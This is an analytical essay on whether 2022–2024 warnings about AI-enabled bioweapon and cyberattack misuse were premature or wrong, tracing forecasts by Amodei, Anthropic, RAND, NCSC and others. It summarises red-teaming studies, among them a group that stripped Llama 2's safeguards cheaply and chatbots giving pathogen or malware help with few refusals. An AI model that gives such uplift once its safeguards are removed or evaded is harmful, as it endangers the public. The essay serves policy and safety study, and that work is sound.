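# The not-yet explanation: AI misuse warnings issued before the dangerous capabilities existed

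## What the not-yet explanation claims

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence model to cause harm. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers, AI developers and governments warned that general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, would help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks that had until then required rare skill. The worst of these attacks would be catastrophes. One survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reported in Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, used a threshold of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. As of October 2026, there is no public record of AI misuse on that scale. The *not-yet explanation* is the claim that the predicted catastrophe has not happened because models were not capable enough during the period in question.

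In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if properly assembled. According to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe, along with ideas about weather conditions and targets. In June of that year Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) ranked bioterrorism first among new ways to turn AI into a weapon, and in July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the US Senate a timeframe of two to three years for the threat.

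Those years have passed, and early in 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* still reported that AI-enabled bioattacks "haven't happened yet". In October 2026 Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, had started a bioweapons project or released a pathogen on its own. There is more evidence of misuse in cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes real intrusions in which attackers used AI, though mostly to speed up or enlarge familiar kinds of attack.

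### Three explanations for a quiet record

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail within three years because water is seeping under the wall and washing out the clay it stands on. Three years later, the dam is still standing. The seepage may never have threatened the wall, the owner may have heeded the warning and lowered the reservoir, or the clay may be washing out as the engineer described, but more slowly than predicted.

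People explain the absence of an AI catastrophe in three ways. Some think the warnings were wrong about the danger. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said bioweapons are rare because they are hard to make and work badly as weapons. They said an attacker cannot aim or time a virus, and a bomb or a gun serves almost any purpose better. Others credit safeguards. According to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. The third explanation, "not yet", is that the warnings came before the dangerous capabilities existed.

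All three explanations can be true. Models in 2023 may have been too weak to help anyone, models in 2026 may be strong enough but have filters that block dangerous requests, and most people who want to kill may have preferred explosives all along. So evidence that safeguards worked in 2026 does not count against the claim that models were too weak in 2023, and it does not show that the danger was ever as large as people warned.

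### Two claims and two dates

The not-yet explanation claims that models from 2022 to 2024 could not give the feared help and that this capability is now arriving. Anyone who says "not yet" is committed to both claims, but it is easy to prove one and assume the other without evidence.

A sceptic who thinks no chatbot will ever teach laboratory skill agrees that the models of 2023 lacked the capability, but would say "no" rather than "not yet". Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, is somewhere between the two positions. According to enikos.gr, he judged in September 2026 that the net effect of models like Claude on biosecurity risk was still relatively limited, but that models built specially for biological research could change this.

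The two claims also need different evidence. Only tests of models that people could use in 2023 can show that the capability was absent then. To show that the capability is arriving, evaluators need results from current models, preferably on tasks that earlier models failed. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cautiously predicted this arrival, saying that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, on evidence that was limited and contested.

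"Not yet" can also refer to either of two dates. The *capability date* is the day a model can give the feared help, and the *harm date* is the day someone uses that help to cause the feared damage. For the dam, the capability date is the day the cavity under the wall is large enough that the next full reservoir will break it, and the harm date is the day of the flood. A run of dry winters could put years between them. The same distinction appears in the summary of Guerra's (2026) opinion piece, *Newly created viruses are a warning*, which calls for defences before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective".

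Human experts give some idea of how long the gap between capability and misuse can be, because they have had the capability for a long time. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the skill and the access to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with the private sector included. Michael Montague, who thinks that turning an assembled genome into a live virus is much harder, estimated 40 to 70. Even on the low estimate, some people could do it and have not. Attackers may also be slow to adopt an existing capability because they have not heard of it, do not trust it or are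 used to other methods.

A lack of recorded incidents is therefore much better evidence about whether harm has occurred than about whether models could help someone cause it. If someone predicted only that models would be able to help by 2025, the absence of deaths does not prove them wrong.

### Uplift, thresholds and precaution

To date the capability, evaluators measure *uplift*, the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task with an AI model, compared with the same person using only other tools such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to measure uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some non-expert participants wrote attack plans with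 ordinary internet search, others wrote them with a model from the start, and a further group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. This allowed evaluators to measure the model's help in making a plan separately from its help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Developers decide how much uplift is too much by setting a *threshold*, a level of dangerous capability that they define in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. On the dam, the threshold would be a red line on a gauge, and the owner would have to lower the water once the seepage passed it. The line has to be there before anyone reads the gauge, because otherwise the owner can always decide that today's reading is acceptable. Gupta and colleagues make much the same point about trials, whose results are hard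 to interpret unless the researchers have fixed the threshold beforehand.

Published thresholds are often imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for CBRN weapons, which is expert-level, interactive instruction that gives a non-specialist enough "material uplift" to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably. The developer did not quantify "material". Such a threshold also covers only capability, while risk usually means the likelihood of a harm together with its severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes model capability as a common proxy for risk. A model can cross a capability threshold without making an attack much more likely, if few people want to attack or some other obstacle stops them.

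Often the developer cannot tell whether a model has passed the threshold. It may then make a *precautionary judgment*, treating the model as past the threshold because it cannot rule this out. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, its tests had not shown that the model reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. This is reasonable, but the date of a precautionary judgment only marks when the developer stopped being confident that the capability was absent. The capability date itself may be later, or earlier if the tests were poor.

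### Warnings that are sensible and do not come true

A *warning* is a statement that some harm may come, and people usually make one so that others will act to prevent it. A *forecast* puts a probability on an event by a certain date. Either can have a *stated horizon*, the period within which the danger is supposed to arrive, such as the engineer's three years. (The "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes for AI models is unrelated; it measures how long a task a model can complete.)

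The engineer said that the dam *will* fail within three years. Taken literally, that was false once three years had passed without a failure. If she had instead put the chance of failure within three years at one in ten, she would have expected the dam to stand and still been right to telephone the village below it. A warning about an unlikely disaster can be sound even though the disaster usually doesn't happen.

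Much of the concern about AI and biology takes this form when people quantify it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model combines the number of people who could make a suitable virus without getting caught, the share of them who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt causes such an epidemic. Without AI help, the estimate is 0.15% a year. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them with the operational plan. Under those assumptions, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to about 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0% if nobody adds new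 protections.

That is roughly a sevenfold increase, which Righetti estimates would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Yet at 1.0% a year, the chance of three years without such an epidemic is about 97%. The inputs are partly guesswork (his 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%), but the conclusion does not depend on the exact value. By his estimates, someone who issued a warning in 2023 and was right about everything should still have expected no such epidemic by 2026, even if models had had the capability from the start.

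The survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland is a forecast of the same type. Alsumaria reports that the researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons by 2030 at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk, and at over 20% without them. On either figure, the most likely outcome is that no such catastrophe occurs by 2030. That outcome would not show that the efforts had been unnecessary, because the estimates already account for their effect.

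Quiet years should still lower the probability somewhat, and by more if the warning gave a high one. But they cannot alone distinguish a bad forecast from a good forecast of something improbable. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. If no attack occurred, that would be only weak evidence against the experts, since events that even a perfect forecaster gives a 50% chance fail to happen half the time.

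### Premature or wrong

A warning is *premature* if it describes the danger correctly but states or implies too early a date. It is *wrong* if it is mistaken about how AI would lead to the harm, whatever the date. The engineer's warning could be either if the dam is still standing, so inspectors have to check the clay beneath it. Suppose they drill under the wall in the fifth year. She was premature if they find a cavity in the place she marked on her drawing and it has grown since the year before, but wrong if they find solid rock.

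For AI, the equivalent of drilling is testing the steps between the model and the harm. Trials would support "premature" if they showed that the models of 2023 gave people little uplift and later models gave a lot, on the same tasks and with similar participants. The uplift should also be on the steps that the warnings were about. Righetti's candidates are finding a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, learning the laboratory skills to build it, and getting the materials without detection. Better scores on a biology quiz would be much weaker evidence, because the quiz may test something that was never an obstacle.

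It would suggest that the warnings were wrong rather than early if models passed every threshold while people who used them still failed in the laboratory as often as before. So would evidence that the help is real but makes no difference to what attackers choose. Olvera argues that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier to plan, so attackers' reasons for preferring them to a virus remain. This is a good argument about attackers who weigh drawbacks and benefits, but a weaker one about the rare person who wants an epidemic for its own sake.

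Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that there is a single barrier and pictured several imperfect layers of defence instead. If they are right, a warning can be right that AI removes one layer but wrong that an attack will follow.

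A later disaster would not settle whether the warning was correct either. If an earthquake destroys the dam in its tenth year, the collapse does not support the engineer's account of the clay. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. If a trained virologist one day caused an epidemic with a model's help, a warning that AI would give untrained people the same power would still have been wrong about who was dangerous.

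## Biological misuse warnings of 2022 and 2023 and the dates they gave

Most of the 2022 and 2023 warnings about AI and biological misuse gave no date for the danger, so they cannot be called premature. People who issued warnings made four kinds of claim: that the danger already existed, that it would arrive by a certain date, that it would arrive at some unspecified time, or that it would arrive only if safeguards were missing. Some combined two of these claims in a single sentence.

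### From drug discovery to the classroom

The earliest of these warnings concerned chemical weapons. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, to talk about how people might misuse drug discovery AI. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company took software that normally steers away from toxic molecules and made it favour them. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues published the result in March 2022 and called it "a wake-up call" for their field.

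The software could already propose such molecules, so the warning about design described an existing capability. Urbina and colleagues gave no date by which anyone would use one, and nobody made any of the molecules. They noted that many companies sell chemical synthesis with few checks, which is a reason to worry that someone could have one made, but they did not test whether this was possible.

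A month later, Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". If attackers already know of more poisons than they could ever use, software that finds new ones doesn't remove any obstacle they face, and the warning is wrong regardless of when the software becomes available.

The first of the 2023 warnings came on 8 March, when Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, gave a Senate committee eight recommendations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). The last was to invest more in biosecurity, because AI might help to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He described the country as "currently unprepared" for such challenges and did not say when they would arrive. The recommendation hardly needed a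 date, since better biodefence would also help against natural epidemics. But because he gave none, no number of years without such a pathogen can count against his warning.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, had one hour to see how far chatbots such as GPT-4 would help them towards causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pandemic viruses and gave general guidance on how someone might obtain them, mostly without refusing. The paper relies on each group's own report of what it had learned.

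Soice and colleagues called this a "qualitative classroom exercise". No group attempted the task without a chatbot, and the students could also use search engines, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped. Nobody tried to carry out the advice, the step at which a sceptic would expect a beginner to fail.

Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, but they attributed this mainly to the lack of a publicly known virus that was both within a beginner's reach and likely to cause one. They expected models to make pandemic agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". On this account, the main thing missing in 2023 was a discovery in virology. The not-yet explanation, which points to weak models, fits this warning badly, because even a much stronger chatbot would not create the danger that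 Soice and colleagues described until a person or a model had also identified such a virus.

In the same month, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which specialists use to design new proteins and other biological molecules. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), he argued that chatbots could give more people access to existing knowledge and help the untrained do what experts can already do, while design tools could help experts make something worse than anything in nature. Sandbrink dated neither danger, and they could arrive years apart. Matheny's warning was about the design of new pathogens, so a chatbot that tutors beginners well would not confirm it.

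### Amodei's testimony, clause by clause

The first of these warnings to specify a number of years came on 25 July 2023, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he explained that some steps in making a bioweapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether models could supply those steps. The models of the time supplied some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei then gave his forecast in one long sentence, each part of which limits what he predicted.

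The sentence starts from "a straightforward extrapolation of today's systems", and Amodei gave the figures behind it. As a rough measure of an AI system's power, he multiplied the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates multiply power by roughly 6 to 20 in one year, 32 to 400 in two years and 180 to 8,000 in three.

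That is a very wide range, and the arithmetic does not show how powerful a model must be to supply a missing step. Amodei based that part of the forecast on Anthropic's study. He described the study to the senators only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings on the rest.

Amodei was extrapolating to the systems "we expect to see in 2-3 years". Counted from the hearing, that means between 25 July 2025 and 25 July 2026. This window opened in the year when developers began to treat models as near or past their biological thresholds, and it has now closed. Elsewhere in the testimony he warned more loosely of grave threats to national security "over the next 2 to 3 years", which would also include 2023 and 2024. The extrapolation is more carefully worded and is the fairer statement to hold him to.

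He then claimed "a substantial risk" without giving a number. That could mean a 20% chance that chatbots would soon be able to help with mass murder, or a 60% chance. If the period he gave passed without chatbots gaining that ability, it would count much less against a 20% forecast than against a 60% one.

Amodei warned of a risk that AI systems "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces". This is a forecast about capability, and "all" sets a high standard, since a model that supplied nine out of ten difficult steps would not meet it. The missing pieces are knowledge. Amodei did not predict that a chatbot would supply money or materials, and he did not say whether the expertise included manual skill. Anthropic kept the list of steps private, with good reason, so outsiders cannot tell when AI systems can supply them all.

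The sentence ends with the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Read strictly, the forecast covers only models without such protections, and Anthropic had already added some to its own. Evaluators can still test the forecast by switching the safeguards off and examining the underlying model. But a lack of recorded misuse while chatbots are filtered does not show that the forecast failed. Amodei doubted that every model would have the protections. He warned that bad actors could build their own model, steal one, or adapt an open one if powerful enough open models appeared.

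Amodei added that this could widen the range of people "with the technical capability" to carry out a large-scale attack. He did not predict that anyone would carry one out. His forecast would come true once an unprotected model could supply the last missing step, even if no one ever used it for that. In the terms used earlier, he forecast a capability date but no harm date.

### How the forecast lost its conditions

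Amodei was the first to drop the condition about guardrails. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, includes his shorter spoken statement. In that version of the forecast, the models supply every missing piece, which enables "many more actors" to mount large-scale biological attacks. The sentence omits both the guardrails and the phrase "technical capability". Shortly afterwards he said that Anthropic had protections in its own models, but he did not present them as a condition of the forecast.

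Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written statements, had already given a shorter timeline before Amodei spoke. He said that several witnesses had put the timeline "at 2 years" before "we see" some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be less. That moves the deadline to July 2025. The word "see" also sounds more like experiencing an attack than reading a test result.

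Reporters mostly worked from the spoken version. Fox News opened by saying AI was "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for biological attacks, then quoted the spoken forecast accurately. The Washington Times (2023) included both the substantial risk and the two-to-three-year timeframe. Neither report included the condition, which the witness did not say aloud.

Science|Business had less excuse for leaving out the condition, because its article quoted Amodei's written remark about technical capability, which comes directly after it. The article also paraphrased the missing pieces as "every step needed to create a bioweapon". Coverage then dropped the number of years too. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened by reporting that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce weapons of mass destruction. By November,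 Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* described Amodei as warning of misuse "in the near future".

Each change is small and none is a fabrication, but together they turned a conditional forecast about what models could do into something close to a prediction of attacks. Someone who remembers the headlines will conclude from the absence of attacks by July 2026 that Amodei was wrong, but the sentence he submitted to the Senate should be tested against what models could do.

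One day after the hearing, Anthropic also blurred the difference between capability and harm in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes the study behind the testimony. Red teaming means testing a system by playing the part of an adversary. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts and Anthropic's staff spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model, using an interface without the monitoring that protected the public version. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. It did so infrequently in most areas, but there were signs that larger models did better.

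Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". These conclusions were expert judgements, not measurements of uplift. Anthropic still wanted to run more experiments, including a comparison with a search engine.

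Anthropic warned that, if unmitigated, such risks "may be actualized in the next two to three years". An actualized risk sounds like harm done, though the phrase could also mean only that the risk has become real. If Anthropic meant harm, it was predicting that people would find the new capability, learn to use it and carry out an attack within the period Amodei had given for the capability alone. That claim is much bolder than his, and the red teaming could not support it, because the experts were testing a model and not the intentions of attackers. Anthropic returned to the two-to-three-year timeframe in October 2024.

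### "Already" and "soon"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also submitted a statement to the July hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he called the use of AI as an intentionally harmful tool "already a possibility with present systems". He cited the MIT exercise and the drug-discovery paper, among other sources. He overstated the exercise's result when he wrote that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving "advice to design pandemic-grade pathogens". The students had spent an hour asking about viruses already known to science. Soice and colleagues thought that smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if released but was out of a non-scientist's reach, and that the other three viruses would probably not cause one even if someone released them on purpose.

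Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, went further in September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he told another Senate subcommittee that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors" in conceiving, designing and implementing biological attacks that would cause pandemics. His written testimony cited no test to support this claim.

Whether Alstott was right depends on what he meant by "assisting". If any useful explanation counts, the claim was probably true of the chatbots of 2023, but a university library would also meet that standard. If he meant help that lets someone succeed who would otherwise fail, the public evidence did not establish it. Two months earlier Amodei, who was well placed to know what the models could do, had described their help as incomplete and unreliable. Alstott also made a more cautious claim, with no date attached,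 that without safeguards better models would keep lowering the barriers until "a lone actor can cause a pandemic".

Experts outside the Senate disagreed about how close the danger was. Science|Business collected some of their views before the UK's AI safety summit that November. Mark Dybul, a global health expert at Georgetown University, said "we're looking at months, not years or decades". This is the shortest timeline in any of these warnings, but he had just said that nobody can predict the pace of change, and it isn't clear what he expected to happen in that time.

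Oliver Crook, who builds biological design tools at Oxford, thought that both chatbots and design tools were "some way off" enabling people to create pandemics. He worried less about schoolchildren than about scientists with PhDs who could now work outside their own specialism. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists doubted that the average person could turn AI's advice into anything real, because laboratory skills take several years to learn. Crook's view fits the not-yet explanation. If Jeffery is right that the obstacle is laboratory practice, a more knowledgeable chatbot may not remove it.

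The most carefully hedged warning of the period came in October 2023 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation in Washington that works on nuclear and biological threats. For *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts, who disagreed about the size of the risk and about which tools posed most of it. Carter and colleagues gave no date more specific than "soon" for when malicious actors could exploit some AI tools to develop agents that are new or more harmful than natural ones. They also wrote of "tremendous uncertainty" about the pace of development and were unsure "if or when" design tools would produce reliable designs for anything as complex as a pathogen.

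Their claim about chatbots gave a condition but no date. They warned that "without appropriate safeguards", someone with little expertise could use a chatbot to learn about dangerous pathogens and find public information on how to obtain them. Significant barriers would remain, including funding, infrastructure, access to materials and practical laboratory knowledge. This claim is more modest than Amodei's because the chatbot would help with background reading but not with most of the work.

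Also in October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, asked whether anyone could rely on safeguards at all. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people access to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made public, and to a version of it with the safeguards removed. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, pretended to be would-be bioterrorists and asked openly for help in obtaining a historical pandemic virus. They had between one and three hours.

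Meta's version almost always refused requests of this kind, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer. Still, none of the participants gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. The altered model invented references and got facts wrong, which wasted a good deal of their time. The researchers could get all the key information from it themselves in under an hour, but they already knew which answers to ignore. Like the MIT exercise, the hackathon had no group that used only the internet, so it did not show how much the model had added.

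It was good evidence about safeguards. Training Llama 2 had cost Meta about $5 million, by the researchers' estimate, and another developer had removed its safeguards for $200. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of "future, more capable" models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. Their evidence that future models would be capable enough was AI's general record of improvement, and they did not say when that would happen. But if they were right about open weights, Amodei's condition would do little to limit his forecast, because once a sufficiently capable open model existed, somebody would have a version without guardrails.

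### Which warnings could have come too early

A warning that gives a date can be premature simply because the date is too early. Of the warnings in the table below, only those from Amodei and Anthropic gave a definite date. If models first became able to fill in all the missing pieces in 2028, for example, Amodei would have been right about the danger but too early with his date. His forecast was conditional on a lack of safeguards, so the models to check are those without them.

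A claim that the danger is already present can also be premature, because it implies a date, the day it is made. If models first gave decisive help in 2025, then Alstott, on the stronger reading of his words, was two years early, and what he told the Senate was untrue at the time. Anyone who uses the not-yet explanation to defend a claim about the present therefore admits that the claim was false when it was made.

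A warning that gives no date cannot be premature. Matheny and Sandbrink gave none, so they can be wrong only about what AI will make possible. The same is true of Kamala Harris, then vice president, whom Semafor quoted on "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions of lives. Carter and colleagues were slightly more specific when they said "soon", which could not reasonably mean 2040, though nobody could name the year in which it ran out. Warnings that depend only on missing safeguards are no easier to call premature unless they also give a date, as Amodei's did.

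| Author | Date | Claim | Stated horizon | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues | March 2022 | Drug-discovery software can design highly toxic molecules | None | Present now (design only) |
| Matheny | 8 March 2023 | AI could help design pathogens worse than natural ones | None | Without a date |
| Soice and colleagues | June 2023 | Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible | "As soon as they are credibly identified" | Without a date |
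| Sandbrink | June 2023 | Chatbots could spread existing knowledge; design tools could enable worse pathogens | None | Without a date |
| Amodei | 25 July 2023 | Models will be able to fill in all the missing pieces | "2-3 years" (July 2025 to July 2026) | By a date, and only if safeguards are missing |
| Bengio | 25 July 2023 | People can use AI as an intentionally harmful tool | "Already" | Present now |
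| Anthropic | 26 July 2023 | Risks of biological misuse may be "actualized" | "Two to three years" | By a date, and only if safeguards are missing |
| Alstott | 19 September 2023 | Existing models can assist attacks that would cause pandemics | "Already" | Present now |
| Alstott | 19 September 2023 | Better models will let a lone actor cause a pandemic | None | Only if safeguards are missing |
| Carter and colleagues | October 2023 | Malicious actors could use AI tools to develop new or more harmful agents | "Soon" | Without a date |
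| Carter and colleagues | October 2023 | Chatbots could help a beginner learn about dangerous pathogens | None | Only if safeguards are missing |
| Gopal and colleagues | October 2023 | Open weights of more capable models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons | None | Only if safeguards are missing, as they will be once weights are public |

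## Cyberattack warnings of 2022 to 2024 and the dates they gave

Warnings about cyberattacks included dates more often than warnings about biology did, and the official British ones also included probabilities. Cyberattacks were already common, so a warning that AI would make them worse needed a baseline for their severity and a way to distinguish AI's contribution from other causes, but none of the main warnings included both.

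### From ChatGPT's release to the Senate

Finland published the early warning with the most precise dates on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) sorted attacks by whether to expect them within two years, in two to five years, or later. According to CIR Magazine's *AI security innovations need to keep pace with cyber attacks*, they expected AI-enabled impersonation and manipulation of victims to grow within two years. They thought attackers would probably develop AI within five years that could find vulnerabilities and plan and carry out whole attack campaigns by itself. That forecast runs to December 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

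Others thought the danger had already arrived. In January 2023 Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) warned that ChatGPT could help less-skilled attackers "effortlessly launch cyberattacks". The security company had used the chatbot to produce every stage of an infection, from a persuasive email to a program that let the attacker control the victim's computer. It had less evidence about real criminals. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) reported that Check Point had found three cases of hackers discussing using the chatbot for malware (malicious software), encryption tools or dark web marketplaces, and that the tools were basic. Criminals were trying ChatGPT, but nobody had shown that it made their attacks more successful.

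The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took a calmer view in March 2023. Two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J, considered the risks "in the near term" in *ChatGPT and large language models*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat*, they saw a low risk of chatbots opening cybercrime to the masses, but thought people with "high technical capabilities" might find chatbots useful.

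Later that month Europol, the EU's police agency, took a darker view in *ChatGPT* (2023). Its specialists looked for criminal uses of the chatbot. When they repeated the exercise with the newer GPT-4, every use they had found still worked, and some of the answers were more advanced. They thought ChatGPT could write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, without the bad grammar that used to give them away. It could also write simple attack tools for someone with no technical knowledge.

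Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT gave was freely available on the internet. The advantage for a criminal was speed and step-by-step guidance, but the agency did not compare chatbot users with people who had only a search engine. It expected "inevitable improvements" in "the coming years", a phrase as hard to date as the "soon" in the biological warnings.

In his Senate testimony that July, Amodei listed cybersecurity among the fields where people might misuse AI "on a grand scale" within two to three years, but the research he described was all about biology.

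### The UK government's forecast "to 2025"

In October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published forecasts of AI risks to 2025. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* accompanied a discussion paper that did not represent official policy (UK government, 2023). Government analysts expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. They thought AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that had been beyond them. They also thought criminals' use of AI was "highly likely" to make ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) more frequent and more sophisticated.

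The analysts were more doubtful about the most advanced uses. They thought criminals would be less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware, and they described experiments in finding vulnerabilities as "significantly less mature". They judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", but did not say whether they meant the beginning or the end of that year. Elsewhere they referred to the next 18 months, which would end in April 2025.

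### What "almost certain" means

"Unlikely" here is one of seven phrases on the Probability Yardstick, a scale British intelligence analysts use that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says analysts prefer phrases to figures because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Defence Intelligence (2023), the part of the Ministry of Defence that devised the first version in the early 2000s, gives a similar reason for the gaps between the ranges.

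The NCSC used the same scale in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024. The examples below come from that assessment and the government's October paper.

| Phrase | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% | Not used in either document |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | Open-source models are more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 (UK government) |
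| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 (UK government) |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Some highly capable states have enough malware to train a model to write more (NCSC) |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | Novices' improved access adds to the ransomware threat within two years (NCSC) |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | Only attackers with expertise, good data and resources manage the more sophisticated uses (NCSC) |
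| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years (NCSC) |

On this scale, the government thought there was a 25% to 35% chance that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, which is much more worrying than "unlikely" suggests in ordinary English. The analysts would not have been badly wrong if full automation had arrived by then, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, asked readers to put numbers on phrases that express probability and found that "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers.

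The yardstick does not show how good the evidence is. Analysts rate that separately, as high, moderate or low confidence, because they can judge something highly likely from information that might soon change. The NCSC's published assessment gives no confidence ratings.

### The NCSC's assessment of January 2024

The NCSC drew on classified intelligence and on industry, academic and public sources. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks over the two years to 24 January 2026. It thought that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree, and that until 2025 they would mostly use it to improve existing methods. Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's head, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary".

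AI would help attackers to research their targets and to deceive people. After a break-in it would help them sort through stolen data quickly for whatever was most valuable, and they could use the data to train better AI. The NCSC also thought it almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. It set out the gains it expected over two years by type of attacker:

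| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
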